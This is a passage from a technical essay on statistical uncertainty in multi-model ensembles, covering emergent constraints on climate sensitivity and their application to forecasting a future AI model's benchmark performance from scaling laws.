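M is the "representative" model, the average that the ensemble would settle at if modellers kept adding models of the same kind. Nobody could run M as a program. Rᵢ is model i's residual, or departure from M. The residuals average zero, have the same variance, Var(R), and are uncorrelated with one another.

To bring in the Earth, the analyst also has to judge that every model in the subset is equally informative about it, so that the Earth has the same covariance with each. This gives

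y* = M + U,

where U is the discrepancy, the difference between the Earth and what the models have in common. The analyst expects it to be zero on average but doesn't know its value. On the exchangeable reading, Var(U) would have to equal Var(R). Here the analyst can make it larger.

The same three statisticians had presented an example in a 2010 talk, *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles*, in which they reconstructed average December-to-February temperatures around the globe between 1980 and 1999. They took the mean of M from a simple energy-balance calculation for each band of latitude, with a generous uncertainty of ±10 °C. They took Var(R) mainly from the spread of the models. They had to set Var(U) by judging how well climate models simulate each band.

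The error of the ensemble mean follows directly. If R̄ is the average of the residuals of N models, then

ensemble mean − y* = (M + R̄) − (M + U) = R̄ − U,

and the variance of this error is

Var(U) + Var(R)/N.

Adding models shrinks only the term containing N, as on the exchangeable reading, so the variance can't fall below Var(U). More models don't help estimate U either, because every model contains M and none contains U. U therefore remains uncertain, unlike Tebaldi and Sansó's common bias.

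Rougier and colleagues work only with means and variances because, for anything finer, "we often lack well-founded judgments". But a mean and a variance don't determine the probability of an extreme value. The regression on temperature variability, Ψ, gives climate sensitivity a mean of 2.80 °C and a standard deviation of 0.65 °C. It assumes a normal distribution, which makes the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C less than half a percent. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, we can conclude only that the chance is no more than about 13%.

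### How much further from the centre than a model?

Rougier and colleagues relate the discrepancy to the spread of the models through an inflation factor, κ (kappa):

Var(U) = κ² · Var(R), with κ at least 1.

Setting κ to 1 recovers exchangeability, at least in means and variances. For surface temperature the suggested value is 1.2, which makes the Earth's typical departure 20% larger than a model's and its variance 44% larger. Sansom and colleagues say κ measures how much less M reveals about the Earth than about a new climate model of the same kind. They think larger values may suit processes that models simulate less well.

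The factor also determines how strongly the models' errors go together. The error of model i is Rᵢ − U, with variance Var(R) + Var(U). Two models share only the U, so the covariance of their errors is Var(U). Their correlation is therefore

Var(U) / (Var(R) + Var(U)) = κ² / (1 + κ²).

At κ = 1 this is one half, and at κ = 1.2 it is 1.44/2.44, or about 0.59. The last column of the table assumes normal distributions.

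| κ | Correlation between two models' errors | Typical error of the mean of unlimited models | Most that averaging can cut a single model's typical error | Chance that the Earth lies outside the range of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 × the models' spread | 29% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.2 × | 23% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 × | 17% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.0 × | 11% | 39% |

In an emergent constraint, we can multiply the residual spread about the regression line by κ. For the Ψ regression, setting κ to 1.2 raises the Earth's residual spread from 0.59 to 0.71 °C and widens the 66% interval from 2.2–3.4 °C to about 2.1–3.5 °C. This is only an illustration, because Rougier and colleagues proposed this value of κ for surface temperature, not climate sensitivity.

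Tying the discrepancy to the models' spread can make the analysis overconfident. If every modelling group adopted the same cloud formula, the models would agree more closely and, with κ fixed, Var(U) would shrink along with Var(R). The analysis would then become more confident about the Earth even if the formula was wrong. An analyst who keeps κ fixed has to believe that disagreement among models is a good guide to the size of their shared error.

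### Starting from the truth instead

Chandler (2013), in *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness*, independently introduced an error common to all the models, but started from the Earth. In the same notation,

M = y* + δ and yᵢ = M + Rᵢ.

The models still scatter around M, but M now differs from the truth by a random error δ that all the models share. This keeps the truth-centred reading but removes its main fault, because averaging more models no longer eliminates the whole error. Chandler also allows some models to differ from M more than others, so the analysis can give the models different weights.

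Sansom and colleagues found that the two approaches give the same answers if all the distributions are normal, the analyst sets matching priors, and M enters the equation for the Earth without rescaling. The reason is easiest to see when the analyst knows almost nothing about M or y* beforehand. Under both approaches, the only information linking M and y* is then that their difference averages zero and has a certain variance, so it doesn't matter which of them comes first.

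With other distributions the answers can differ. Rougier and colleagues also showed that, for means and variances, a simplified version of Chandler's approach is a special case of theirs if the Earth equals a multiple of M plus a discrepancy. A multiple other than one makes sense when the analyst already knows something about y*. After learning M, the analyst should then expect the Earth to lie between M and the earlier estimate.

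The larger practical difference is how the analyst sets the size of the shared error. Chandler suggests estimating it from the present climate by squaring the difference between the observation and M. Sansom and colleagues object that one observation carries very little information and may be an outlier. If M matched the observed temperature exactly, even by luck, the estimated variance would be zero.

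Chandler then increases the variance for the future, but assumes that the expected future error equals today's error. If M is 2 °C too cold now, the best guess is that it will be 2 °C too cold in 2090. This assumption rules out an emergent constraint, which uses the models to estimate how a present error relates to a future one.

### Warmer winters in the Arctic

Sansom and colleagues combined the discrepancy with a regression. They used 13 climate models from CMIP's fifth phase to project how much Arctic winters will warm between 1975–2005 and 2069–2099 under a middling scenario for emissions. At each point on the map, x is the winter temperature in the earlier period and y the temperature in the later one. Writing Mₓ and M_y for the representative model's two temperatures, and leaving out year-to-year variability, their equations are

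yᵢ = M_y + b·(xᵢ − Mₓ) + a residual with variance s²,
y* = M_y + b·(x* − Mₓ) + a residual with variance κ²s².

A weaker assumption is that the Earth follows the same regression line as the models but may lie further from it, by a factor κ. Its present temperature may also lie further from Mₓ than a model's does, by the same factor. Here κ is set to 1.2.

Warming is y − x, so it changes by b − 1 for each extra degree of present temperature. If b is 1, the present temperature does not help predict the warming. Around much of the Arctic ice edge, b is below 1 for a well-understood physical reason. A model that is too cold today tends to have too much sea ice, so it has more bright ice to lose and warms more as dark water replaces it.

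Near Devon Island in northern Canada, the representative model warms by 6.6 °C. Real winters there are an estimated 3.7 °C warmer than the model's, and b is 0.4. The regression therefore lowers the projected warming by 0.6 × 3.7, or 2.2 °C, to about 4.4 °C. It also reduces the standard deviation from 3.9 to 3.2 °C.

The relation lowers projected warming by more than 2 °C in parts of the region, and by up to 3 °C in the far north of Canada. Around the ice edge, it cuts the standard deviation by 20 to 30%. It helps much less near Svalbard, where b is 1.4 but could plausibly be 1. There it adds 1.1 °C (90% range −1.6 to 4.8 °C) to a projected warming of 10.5 °C.

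The gain in precision doesn't show whether a κ of 1.2 is large enough. Sansom and colleagues compared the standard deviation with and without the relation, and κ increases both. A larger κ would widen the final interval but leave the percentage reduction much the same.

Sansom and colleagues also dealt with a fault in the fitted slope. A single run of a climate model contains chance variations in weather, even over thirty years, so its x is partly noise. Noise in the predictor flattens a regression line, which statisticians call regression dilution. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the real differences between models, the estimated b is only 80% of its true value. They avoided this by using several runs of most models, 50 in total for the earlier period and 39 for the later one. The effect was small in the Arctic because the models differ so much there, but it could matter more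 for quantities on which they differ less.

### Whether the Earth should share the slope

Giving the Earth the same b as the models is a strong assumption. Sansom and colleagues defend it by restricting the method to relations with a physical explanation that should also apply to the Earth. They reserve the term "emergent constraint" for these and call the rest "emergent relationships". The discrepancy then allows for the models' other errors.

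An analyst can also change the slope without meaning to. Rougier and colleagues worried that models in close agreement would make the discrepancy implausibly small, so they suggested adding a fixed amount of variance to it. In a regression, this means adding D² to the Earth's variance in x and a similar amount to its variance in y, with no link between the two additions. The slope for the Earth is the covariance of x* and y* divided by the variance of x*. If σₓ is the spread of the models' x values, it becomes

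b × κ²σₓ² / (κ²σₓ² + D²).

The addition increases the denominator and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the slope shrinks towards zero. This would move the centre of the projection, although the addition was meant to make the projection more cautious. If D equals κσₓ, the slope is halved. Near Devon Island it would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the relation would lower the projected warming by 3.0 °C instead of 2.2 °C. Where b is 1, halving it would create a relation between present temperature and warming that the models don't show.

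Sansom and colleagues call this shrinkage "difficult to defend" when the relation has a physical basis. They show that an analyst can keep the slope unchanged by adding the extra variance to the residual about the line instead. Shrinking the slope would be reasonable if the analyst thought that part of the Earth's present departure from the models had causes with no effect on the future, but the analyst should then argue for the smaller slope openly.

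Physical reasoning may also support a slope that is wrong for the Earth, as it did for the models without a deep ocean in the artificial case that Sanderson and colleagues built. In that case, increasing only the residual spread would have left the estimate centred on the wrong line.

### Which models to include

The Arctic study began with more than 40 models from over 20 centres. Sansom and colleagues kept one per centre, usually the most recent and complete version, and chose models with similar resolution but as few shared components as possible. Rougier and colleagues had instead picked the models they judged most similar to one they knew well.

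Both subsets can be exchangeable, but they support different estimates of the discrepancy because Var(R) is smaller when the models are similar. If the typical departure is 1 °C among the similar models and 2 °C among the others, a κ of 1.2 implies typical discrepancies of 1.2 °C and 2.4 °C. Sansom and colleagues kept κ at 1.2 for consistency with the earlier work. But κ is a ratio, so a value chosen for one kind of ensemble may not suit another. A group of similar models probably needs a larger κ, because their agreement partly reflects their common design.

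The selection of models can also change the slope. Sansom and colleagues found a much stronger relation north of Alaska than an earlier study with 22 models had. They traced the difference to four models they had left out. Two of these were far too warm in the present and two far too cold, yet all four warmed by similar amounts, which flattened the earlier study's line. We have no test against the Earth to determine which slope is right.

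Researchers thin an ensemble because some of its models share ancestry, which makes it harder to tell whether agreement between models is a sign of robustness, as the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes explains in *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles*. A cluster of related models far from the others can also pull a regression line towards itself.

However, thinning doesn't remove errors that all the models share. Suppose sixteen models are really eight pairs of duplicates. With κ at 1.2, the typical error of their mean is 1.25 times the models' spread, compared with 1.23 times if all sixteen were distinct. The discrepancy accounts for most of the error in both cases.

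Other ways of handling ancestry also have problems. Analysts can group models by how similar their output is, but Sansom and colleagues note that this sometimes puts models with little in common close together. A statistical model with a separate level for each family would be more principled, but the families overlap, since one centre's atmosphere model may run with another's ocean model. Sansom and colleagues recommend choosing a subset of models and documenting the choice, and suggest that each centre could nominate one main model for analysis.

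They checked the selection by leaving out each model in turn and predicting it from the other twelve. When they withheld only the left-out model's future, the predictions failed a test of exchangeability at just two points on the map. With 13 models, such a test can detect only large departures from exchangeability, and it can't test κ, which enters only when the target is the Earth.

### Giving the Earth a line of its own

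Williamson and Sansom go further and let the Earth have its own intercept, slope and residual spread:

y* given x* ~ Normal(a* + b*·x*, s*²).

The starred values are uncertain, with distributions centred on the models' values, a, b and s. An analyst who is unsure whether missing processes make every model's climate sensitivity too high or too low widens the distribution of a*. An analyst who is unsure whether a missing feedback changes the strength of the relation widens the distribution of b*. Uncertainty in s* covers the possibility that the Earth lies further from its line than models lie from theirs. Removing this extra uncertainty gives the standard regression.

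To make sense of a line for the Earth, which supplies only one point, Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining the next generation of climate models, with finer grids and better formulas. A regression on a very large number of these models would give a slightly different line, and the generation after that would give another. The starred values are the ones this sequence would approach as the models kept improving. A scientist who finds it hard to think about the Earth's slope directly can ask how much the slope might change from one generation to the next.

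Even the endpoint of this progression would be an idealized class of models, not the Earth, so s* must still account for the difference between them. The approach also assumes that successive generations improve in ways that matter for the relation. If every generation omits the same process, the slope may hardly change, and scientists will underestimate their uncertainty about the Earth.

Williamson and Sansom first tried giving the starred values as much extra uncertainty as the regression already had about a, b and s. The 66% interval from Ψ barely changed, from 2.20–3.41 °C to 2.17–3.43 °C. They assumed the same correlation of −0.95 between intercept and slope, so the added uncertainties in the two mostly cancel at the Earth's Ψ, as the original ones do in the standard regression. Someone who expects all the models to err in the same direction at every value of Ψ would not want this cancellation.

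### Four levels of confidence

Williamson and Sansom help scientists choose the amount of extra doubt by asking them how confident they are that the relation holds for the Earth. They then convert the answer into a probability that the Earth's slope is below zero. At 90% confidence, for example, they split the remaining 10% equally between slopes below zero and slopes above some high value, so a negative slope has a probability of 5%.

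They set the other quantities to match. If the slope were zero, Ψ would provide no information, and the estimate should return to the earlier scientific view, which they take to be 3 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, from the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The lower the stated confidence, the more probability they give to an intercept above 3 °C and to a residual spread above 1.5 °C.

The last column of the table gives the κ that would produce about the same 66% interval if the analyst inflated only the residual spread.

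| Confidence in the relation | Chance of a negative slope | 66% interval | 90% interval | Equivalent κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (99%) | 0.5% | 2.17–3.43 °C | 1.55–4.05 °C | 1.0 |
| Very likely (90%) | 5% | 2.08–3.51 °C | 1.33–4.26 °C | 1.2 |
| Likely (66%) | 17% | 1.80–3.76 °C | 0.80–4.79 °C | 1.7 |
| Coin flip (50%) | 25% | 1.53–4.06 °C | 0.31–5.27 °C | 2.2 |

The 66% intervals in Williamson and Sansom's preprint differ from these published figures by a few hundredths of a degree, ranging from 2.19–3.43 °C to 1.56–4.05 °C.

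The labels make the doubt sound larger than it is. Someone at the "coin flip" level still assigns a 75% chance to a positive slope, and the interval is somewhat narrower than the IPCC's range. Even the lowest level therefore assumes a good physical argument. Williamson and Sansom don't say which level suits the Ψ relation, since they are not physicists.

The extra doubt matters most for high sensitivities. The chance of exceeding 4.5 °C rises to between 2.5 and 5% at the "very likely" level, and to more than 5% at the "likely" level.

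At the "coin flip" level, the 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 5.99 °C. The low end shows a weakness of the method, because a negative sensitivity would mean that extra carbon dioxide cools the planet. Williamson and Sansom accept that a distribution with a longer tail towards high values may be more realistic. An analyst can use such a distribution for the Earth without changing the regression across the models.

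The centre stays at about 2.8 °C at every level, because the starred values are centred on the models' line. This makes little difference for Ψ, as the earlier best guess was 3 °C. It matters more for the relation with atmospheric mixing that Sherwood and colleagues proposed. Its 66% interval widens from 3.59–5.02 °C to 2.61–6.04 °C at the "likely" level, but remains centred near 4.3 °C. A scientist who thought the mixing relation equally likely to hold for the Earth or to be irrelevant would have a best estimate of about 3.7 °C, halfway between 4.3 and 3 °C. The default settings would instead leave the estimate near 4.3 °C and only make it less certain.

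Scientists who know the direction of an error can shift the centre. If they think a missing process makes every model's sensitivity 1 °C too low, they can raise a* by 1 °C. The default settings are for people who have doubts but no view about the direction of the error. The satellite record of the Earth's energy budget is evidence against low sensitivities, so anyone persuaded by it has such a view.

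Widening the intervals also reduces the conflict between Ψ and mixing, whose standard 66% intervals don't overlap. The widened intervals overlap from 3.19 to 3.51 °C at the "very likely" level and from 2.61 to 3.76 °C at the "likely" level, but these overlaps are not combined estimates.

### What could settle the size of the doubt

Every version of the method needs a number that the ensemble can't supply. Sansom and colleagues explain that nobody can estimate the future discrepancy from data, because there are no observations of the future. Even the present discrepancy would be hard to estimate well, because it changes so slowly that scientists would need an extremely long record to see more than one independent value.

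Observations can show what κ would have been for quantities other than climate sensitivity. The nearly flat rank histograms for the present climate suggest a value close to 1, or slightly below. The regional temperature trends that van Oldenborgh and colleagues studied fell in the models' outer tails two to four times as often as expected, which suggests a larger κ, between about 1.3 and 2 if the distributions are normal and the models have no overall bias. Neither estimate necessarily applies to climate sensitivity, but the trends are a reason to doubt that 1.2 is a safe choice for every aspect of climate change.

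In 2019, Williamson and Sansom asked scientists to imagine how the relation for Ψ might change in better models. The relation then failed to hold in CMIP6, the next generation of models. That makes "virtually certain" hard to defend as a level of confidence, and probably "very likely" as well. It doesn't reveal the Earth's slope, since the newer models may have their own faults.

None of this determines a single value of κ. Two scientists could accept the same sixteen models and the same measurement of Ψ but choose different values of κ, and no measurement available today could show which of them was right. If both used normal distributions, a scientist who chose a κ of 1.2 would put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C at about 1%, while one who chose a κ of 2 would put it at about 8%.

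## What changes when the target is an AI model that does not yet exist?

Nobody can measure the Earth's climate sensitivity, so scientists can argue for decades about how far the Earth might lie from a regression line. An AI model that does not yet exist may be on sale within a year, and forecasters can then check how far it is from their curve. But developers keep changing how they build language models, while the physics of the Earth stays the same.

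### From benchmark scores to a forecast

The standard way to forecast a language model uses only one developer's own training runs. The developer trains a family of models, which share a recipe (the same design, data and training method) but differ in size, and fits a straight line:

log(error) = a_f + b_f · log(C)

C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the subscript f marks the family. Reading the line at a larger C gives a forecast for a bigger model. This also assumes that the bigger model will behave like the smaller ones, but the developer chooses the training recipe and can keep it the same.

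Ruan and colleagues explain that outsiders can rarely do this, because training many models costs too much, public families usually come in only three to five sizes, and each fitted line holds for only one training recipe. Their observational scaling law instead uses models that other developers have already released. Some families perform much better than others with the same compute, so a single line of performance against compute won't fit them all. Ruan and colleagues therefore relate compute to a measure of ability, and that measure to performance.

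Ruan and colleagues began with the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including exam questions, school mathematics and short programming tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few weighted sums of the scores can capture most of the variation between models. Principal component analysis finds the sum that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general ability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. They therefore summarized each model m with three numbers, written Sₘ.

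Two equations connect compute to a harder task, on which the model gets a share yₘ right:

Sₘ ≈ ν_f + θ_f · log(Cₘ)
ln(yₘ / (1 − yₘ)) ≈ α + β · Sₘ

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of success, which is zero when y is 50%. Using log-odds turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%.

Each family has its own ν_f and θ_f, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability, but all families share the benchmark weights and the curve from ability to the task (α and β). Two models with the same three ability numbers should therefore do about equally well on the harder task, regardless of who made them or how much compute they took.

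For a model that already exists, a forecaster needs only the shared curve, so Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent even though its training compute is secret. A model that doesn't exist yet has no benchmark scores, so the forecaster must first estimate its ability from its planned compute and the line relating compute to ability in its model family. By contrast, the Earth's Ψ (the measure of temperature variability) has been measured. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) note that Ruan and colleagues' method assumes the target model has already been trained.

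Planned compute may also predict only part of a model's ability. Ruan and colleagues found that all three components generally rose with compute within model families. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeated the component analysis on a much larger collection of models and found a clear rise only in the first component (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*).

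### Later versions

Several successors share more parameters between model families. In the version by Maia Polo and colleagues, every family has the same slopes linking its skills to model size and amount of training text. Only the starting level differs, so testing one model from a new family is enough to place that family. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, kept the common slopes and treated the starting levels as draws from a normal distribution. They fitted this hierarchical version to 285 models in 170 families. It gives prediction intervals, whereas the earlier methods gave only single best estimates.

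Common slopes are a strong assumption. *AI Cartography* (2026) let the slope vary with the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture and the way people deploy the model, and found that its standard deviation was 94% of its average. If the slopes were normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative. Some of this variation comes from differences between benchmarks, so the 94% figure doesn't show that families differ this much on any one task.

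Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, left compute out altogether. They gave each model a single ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness k:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(k_b · (Aₘ − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when ability matches difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models' abilities can be compared even if the models share no benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler scale to a separate collection of results and ranked 74 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

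A scale like this is a slightly unusual predictor because, as Epoch AI notes, a model's value may shift when other models are added to the fit, even if its own scores stay the same. By contrast, the observed Ψ of the Earth doesn't change when a modelling centre submits another climate model.

### The Earth and the future model as targets

A forecaster again needs conditional exchangeability to use the shared curve. Among language models with the same measured ability, knowing which one is the future model must not change what the forecaster expects of y. If the forecast starts from compute, knowing which one is the future model must also not change the ability the forecaster expects among models with the same compute.

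| | The Earth | A future AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | A planet, compared with computer programs | A language model, compared with language models |
| Predictor x* | Measured, with some error | Unknown until the model exists |
| Response y* | Out of reach for centuries | Measurable soon after release |
| Aim of the models in the ensemble | To reproduce the target | Unrelated to the target |
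| Earlier targets to learn from | None | Every model released after an earlier fit |
| What an analyst knows about the target | It has every process the climate models lack | Its date, developer, scale and training method |

A future AI model is more like existing AI models than the Earth is like its simulations, because the same industry will build it, probably with similar methods. But it could use a new training method that all existing models lack, as every model in the artificial climate example lacked a deep ocean. Zhang and colleagues say that a new class of recipe could raise what models achieve at a given compute, and that forecasters would notice only when newer models began to outperform the old fit's predictions.

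The truth-centred reading does not apply to a future AI model. Existing language models are not attempts to copy the future one, so we have no reason to expect the future model to fall exactly on their curve. A forecast interval therefore has to include the future model's own residual.

The greatest advantage is that the forecast can be checked once the model is released. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted just over three months, so new targets appear often. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and by September had collected 20 newer models to test them on. With 20 independent targets, a forecaster could estimate the typical size of the discrepancy to within about 16%, and so measure κ (the ratio of the target's typical departure to a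 model's) instead of relying on judgement. Models from the same family would count for less because they are not independent.

This measurement describes past targets, so applying it to the next release means assuming that release will depart from the curve in the way earlier ones did. That assumption is easier to defend than a κ chosen without any observed discrepancy, but it is still an assumption of exchangeability, now applied to successive releases.

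### What the label reveals

A forecaster usually knows who will build a model, roughly when, and at what scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much such facts matter once compute is known. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

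log-odds of the score = constant + slope · log(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance depended on the date and the developer. Matching the performance of late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as the small firms that served as the baseline. A fit that ignored these effects would make predictable errors for a new model from an efficient developer.

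The residuals also varied widely. After accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so a 41-fold difference in efficiency changes them by about 1.27. Two models from the same developer and period, with the same compute, could therefore score 35% and 65%.

Measured ability accounts for much of this, which is why we put it between compute and the task. But knowing the developer still helps somewhat with prediction. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models, made by Anthropic, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of newer benchmarks, which found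 a large general component and a second that was only borderline significant. The five models that scored highest on the second were all Claude models. High scores on this component went with strength in agent tasks and weakness in vision and advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Existing benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, but the case for exchangeability differs. A future model should stay near the curve in the deep world whatever its developer concentrates on, but in the contingent world only if its developer divides the effort much as earlier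 developers did. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data as possibly stronger evidence.

High correlations between benchmarks don't establish that the same relationships will hold for a future model. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and its index, but the index includes those benchmarks, and general ability is closely tied to training compute and release date. A benchmark tested on models from a wide range of dates can look closely related to the index because newer models are better at nearly everything.

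A forecaster also knows that the developer thought the model good enough to release. Suppose a developer trains five candidates that scatter normally about the line and releases the best. On average, it will lie 1.16 residual spreads above the line for all candidates. This doesn't bias the forecast if the developers of the existing models did the same, because the line is then fitted to models that were also the best of five. But if the future model is the best of ten, it should lie about 0.4 spreads above that fitted line.

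A top score doesn't imply a large positive residual, though. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. GPT-4.5 was the best model in their last period, but relative to its developer's other models, it used compute less efficiently than Llama 2 70B, the best in the first period. Its high score came mainly from its scale, which moves a model along the line without increasing its residual.

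### Exchangeable within a family

Forecasters can use what they know about a model's origins without entirely giving up exchangeability. Under partial exchangeability, models within a family are exchangeable given their size and training data, and the families themselves are exchangeable. Individual models from different families are not exchangeable, because models in the same family tend to deviate from the overall trend line in the same direction.

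The simplest statistical model gives family f a shared departure u_f, with standard deviation τ, and each member its own residual, with standard deviation s. If the line is known exactly and the forecaster has already tested n members of the family, the variance of a forecast for a further member is

s² + 1 / (1/τ² + n/s²).

The first term is the new model's own residual. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the family's departure, which shrinks with each related model tested. Suppose τ is 8 percentage points and s is 4.

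| Family members already tested | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|
| None (a new family) | 8.9 points |
| 1 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 4.4 points |
| Unlimited | 4.0 points |

Testing even one relative of the future AI model helps a lot. The Earth has no relatives among the climate models, so climate scientists can't learn about it this way.

It is hard to decide which models belong to the same family. A developer's next flagship may share a name with the last one but use new data and a new training method. In the made-up case, treating it as the fifth member of a known family instead of the first member of a new one halves the stated uncertainty. Cai and colleagues put base models and their instruction-trained versions in separate families because the effect of the extra training is hard to predict. Under that rule, their families have fewer than two members on average, so many forecasts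 can use at most one related model.

A forecaster has to treat a new family's departure as one more draw from the distribution of families. This repeats, at the level of families, the step from climate models to the Earth. Cai and colleagues describe their families as "a working grouping" and not a probability sample, so their intervals measure uncertainty under the fitted statistical model. The distribution also includes families from small and inexperienced developers, which may be a poor guide to a leading developer's flagship model. A forecaster could add a further level for developers, but there are few leading developers from which to estimate it, and Mertens and colleagues singled out only ten.

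### Models that resemble one another

Shared families also make an ensemble less informative than its size suggests. The 77 models in the original study came from 21 families, nearly four per family. If residuals within a family had a correlation of 0.8, the 77 models would estimate the average level of the line about as precisely as 25 unrelated models.

Models from different families also resemble each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, the figures were 60% and 33%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that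 both got wrong.

Some of the shared errors come from the questions, since many models will pick the same tempting wrong answer. But that doesn't explain why models with the same developer or underlying architecture shared errors at a higher rate. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for developer and architecture.

This suggests that the best models are too alike to count as fully independent examples. The evidence is indirect, because the regression depends on how total scores depart from a curve, not on which wrong answers the models choose. Still, close agreement among the best models may make the scatter near the frontier look small, and a forecaster who assumes the next model will be equally close could be overconfident.

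Pooling models does not reliably remove such errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some models resemble others because developers trained them on text that other models wrote. This is called distillation when the aim is to pass on a stronger model's abilities. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, and Ruan and colleagues found that they were far more capable for their compute than other families. They think this is probably because Phi's recorded compute leaves out the work of generating the text. Mertens and colleagues also found the largest developer effect for Microsoft. In the regression, a distilled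 model partly duplicates its teacher, and its compute is a misleading predictor of its ability.

### A population that drifts

Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they choose training data accordingly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the effect in 56 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When every model was given the same extra training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks, the older models improved much more and the gap nearly vanished.

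The team also ran the experiment in reverse. Giving only the older models some of this extra training produced a gap like the original one, and giving both groups more training removed it. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions in the format of MMLU. They also gained an advantage on two other benchmarks once the team rewrote those in the same format, which makes leaked test questions an unlikely explanation.

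Such practice can invalidate the shared curve as well as the link from compute to ability. Suppose it raises a new model's benchmark score by 7 points but doesn't improve its performance as an agent. If agent performance rose by 1.5 points per benchmark point among older models, the forecast for the new model would be about 10 points too high. The score is correct, but the relationship among older models gives the wrong forecast from it, as with the climate models that get plant evaporation right for the wrong reasons.

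The bias can also go the other way. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. Many of these fits rely heavily on open-weight models. If those models' benchmark scores overstate their performance on other tasks, a proprietary model with the same scores should do better on those tasks than the curve predicts.

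Zhang and colleagues tested for drift in thousands of open-weight models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given training compute exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period, usually a few months long, and checked it on models from the next. They used only the range of compute that both periods covered, so a poor fit in the later period would point to drift rather than extrapolation.

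For four benchmarks, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. That is fairly stable, although an error of two points could mean twice as many models above the boundary as expected. Instruction-following drifted somewhat in the earliest comparison. The boundary for hard mathematics problems kept rising, mainly among models with the most compute. In a separate fit by model size, the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period of the data, though some of that gain may reflect longer training. A forecaster who had measured the discrepancy only on the four stable benchmarks would not have foreseen the change in mathematics.

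## What does predicting beyond the strongest existing model add to the risk?

Zhang and colleagues tested for drift only within the range of compute that their data covered. A forecast for a future frontier model can't stay within such limits. The model's developer will probably use more compute than anyone has before, and if the model becomes the strongest, it will be more capable than every model in the fit.

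Estimating y is interpolation when x* lies inside the range of the data and extrapolation when it lies outside. Emergent constraints usually interpolate. The Earth's Ψ (the measure of temperature variability) is close to the average of the climate models, and *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* recommends that an observed predictor fall well within the models' range. In *Solar Cycle as a Distinct Line of Evidence* (2023), which estimates how much the Earth warms while carbon dioxide is still rising, the observation lies at the centre of the model points. All the plausible regression lines pass close together there, so the exact slope hardly affects the estimate.

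The Earth sometimes falls outside the ensemble, as Myhre and colleagues found for the rise in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming. A regression on that quantity would have to extrapolate. A climate scientist who discovers this can look for another predictor, but an AI forecaster who wants to know about the next frontier model has to extrapolate, because the question is about a model stronger than any that exists.

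### What the formula charges for distance

For a straight line fitted to n models, the variance of a prediction at x* is

σ² · (1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx).

Cox and colleagues used this formula for Ψ, where σ is the residual spread and Sxx is the sum of the models' squared distances from their average predictor, x̄. The last term grows with the target's distance from x̄, because an error in the slope shifts the line more at points farther from x̄.

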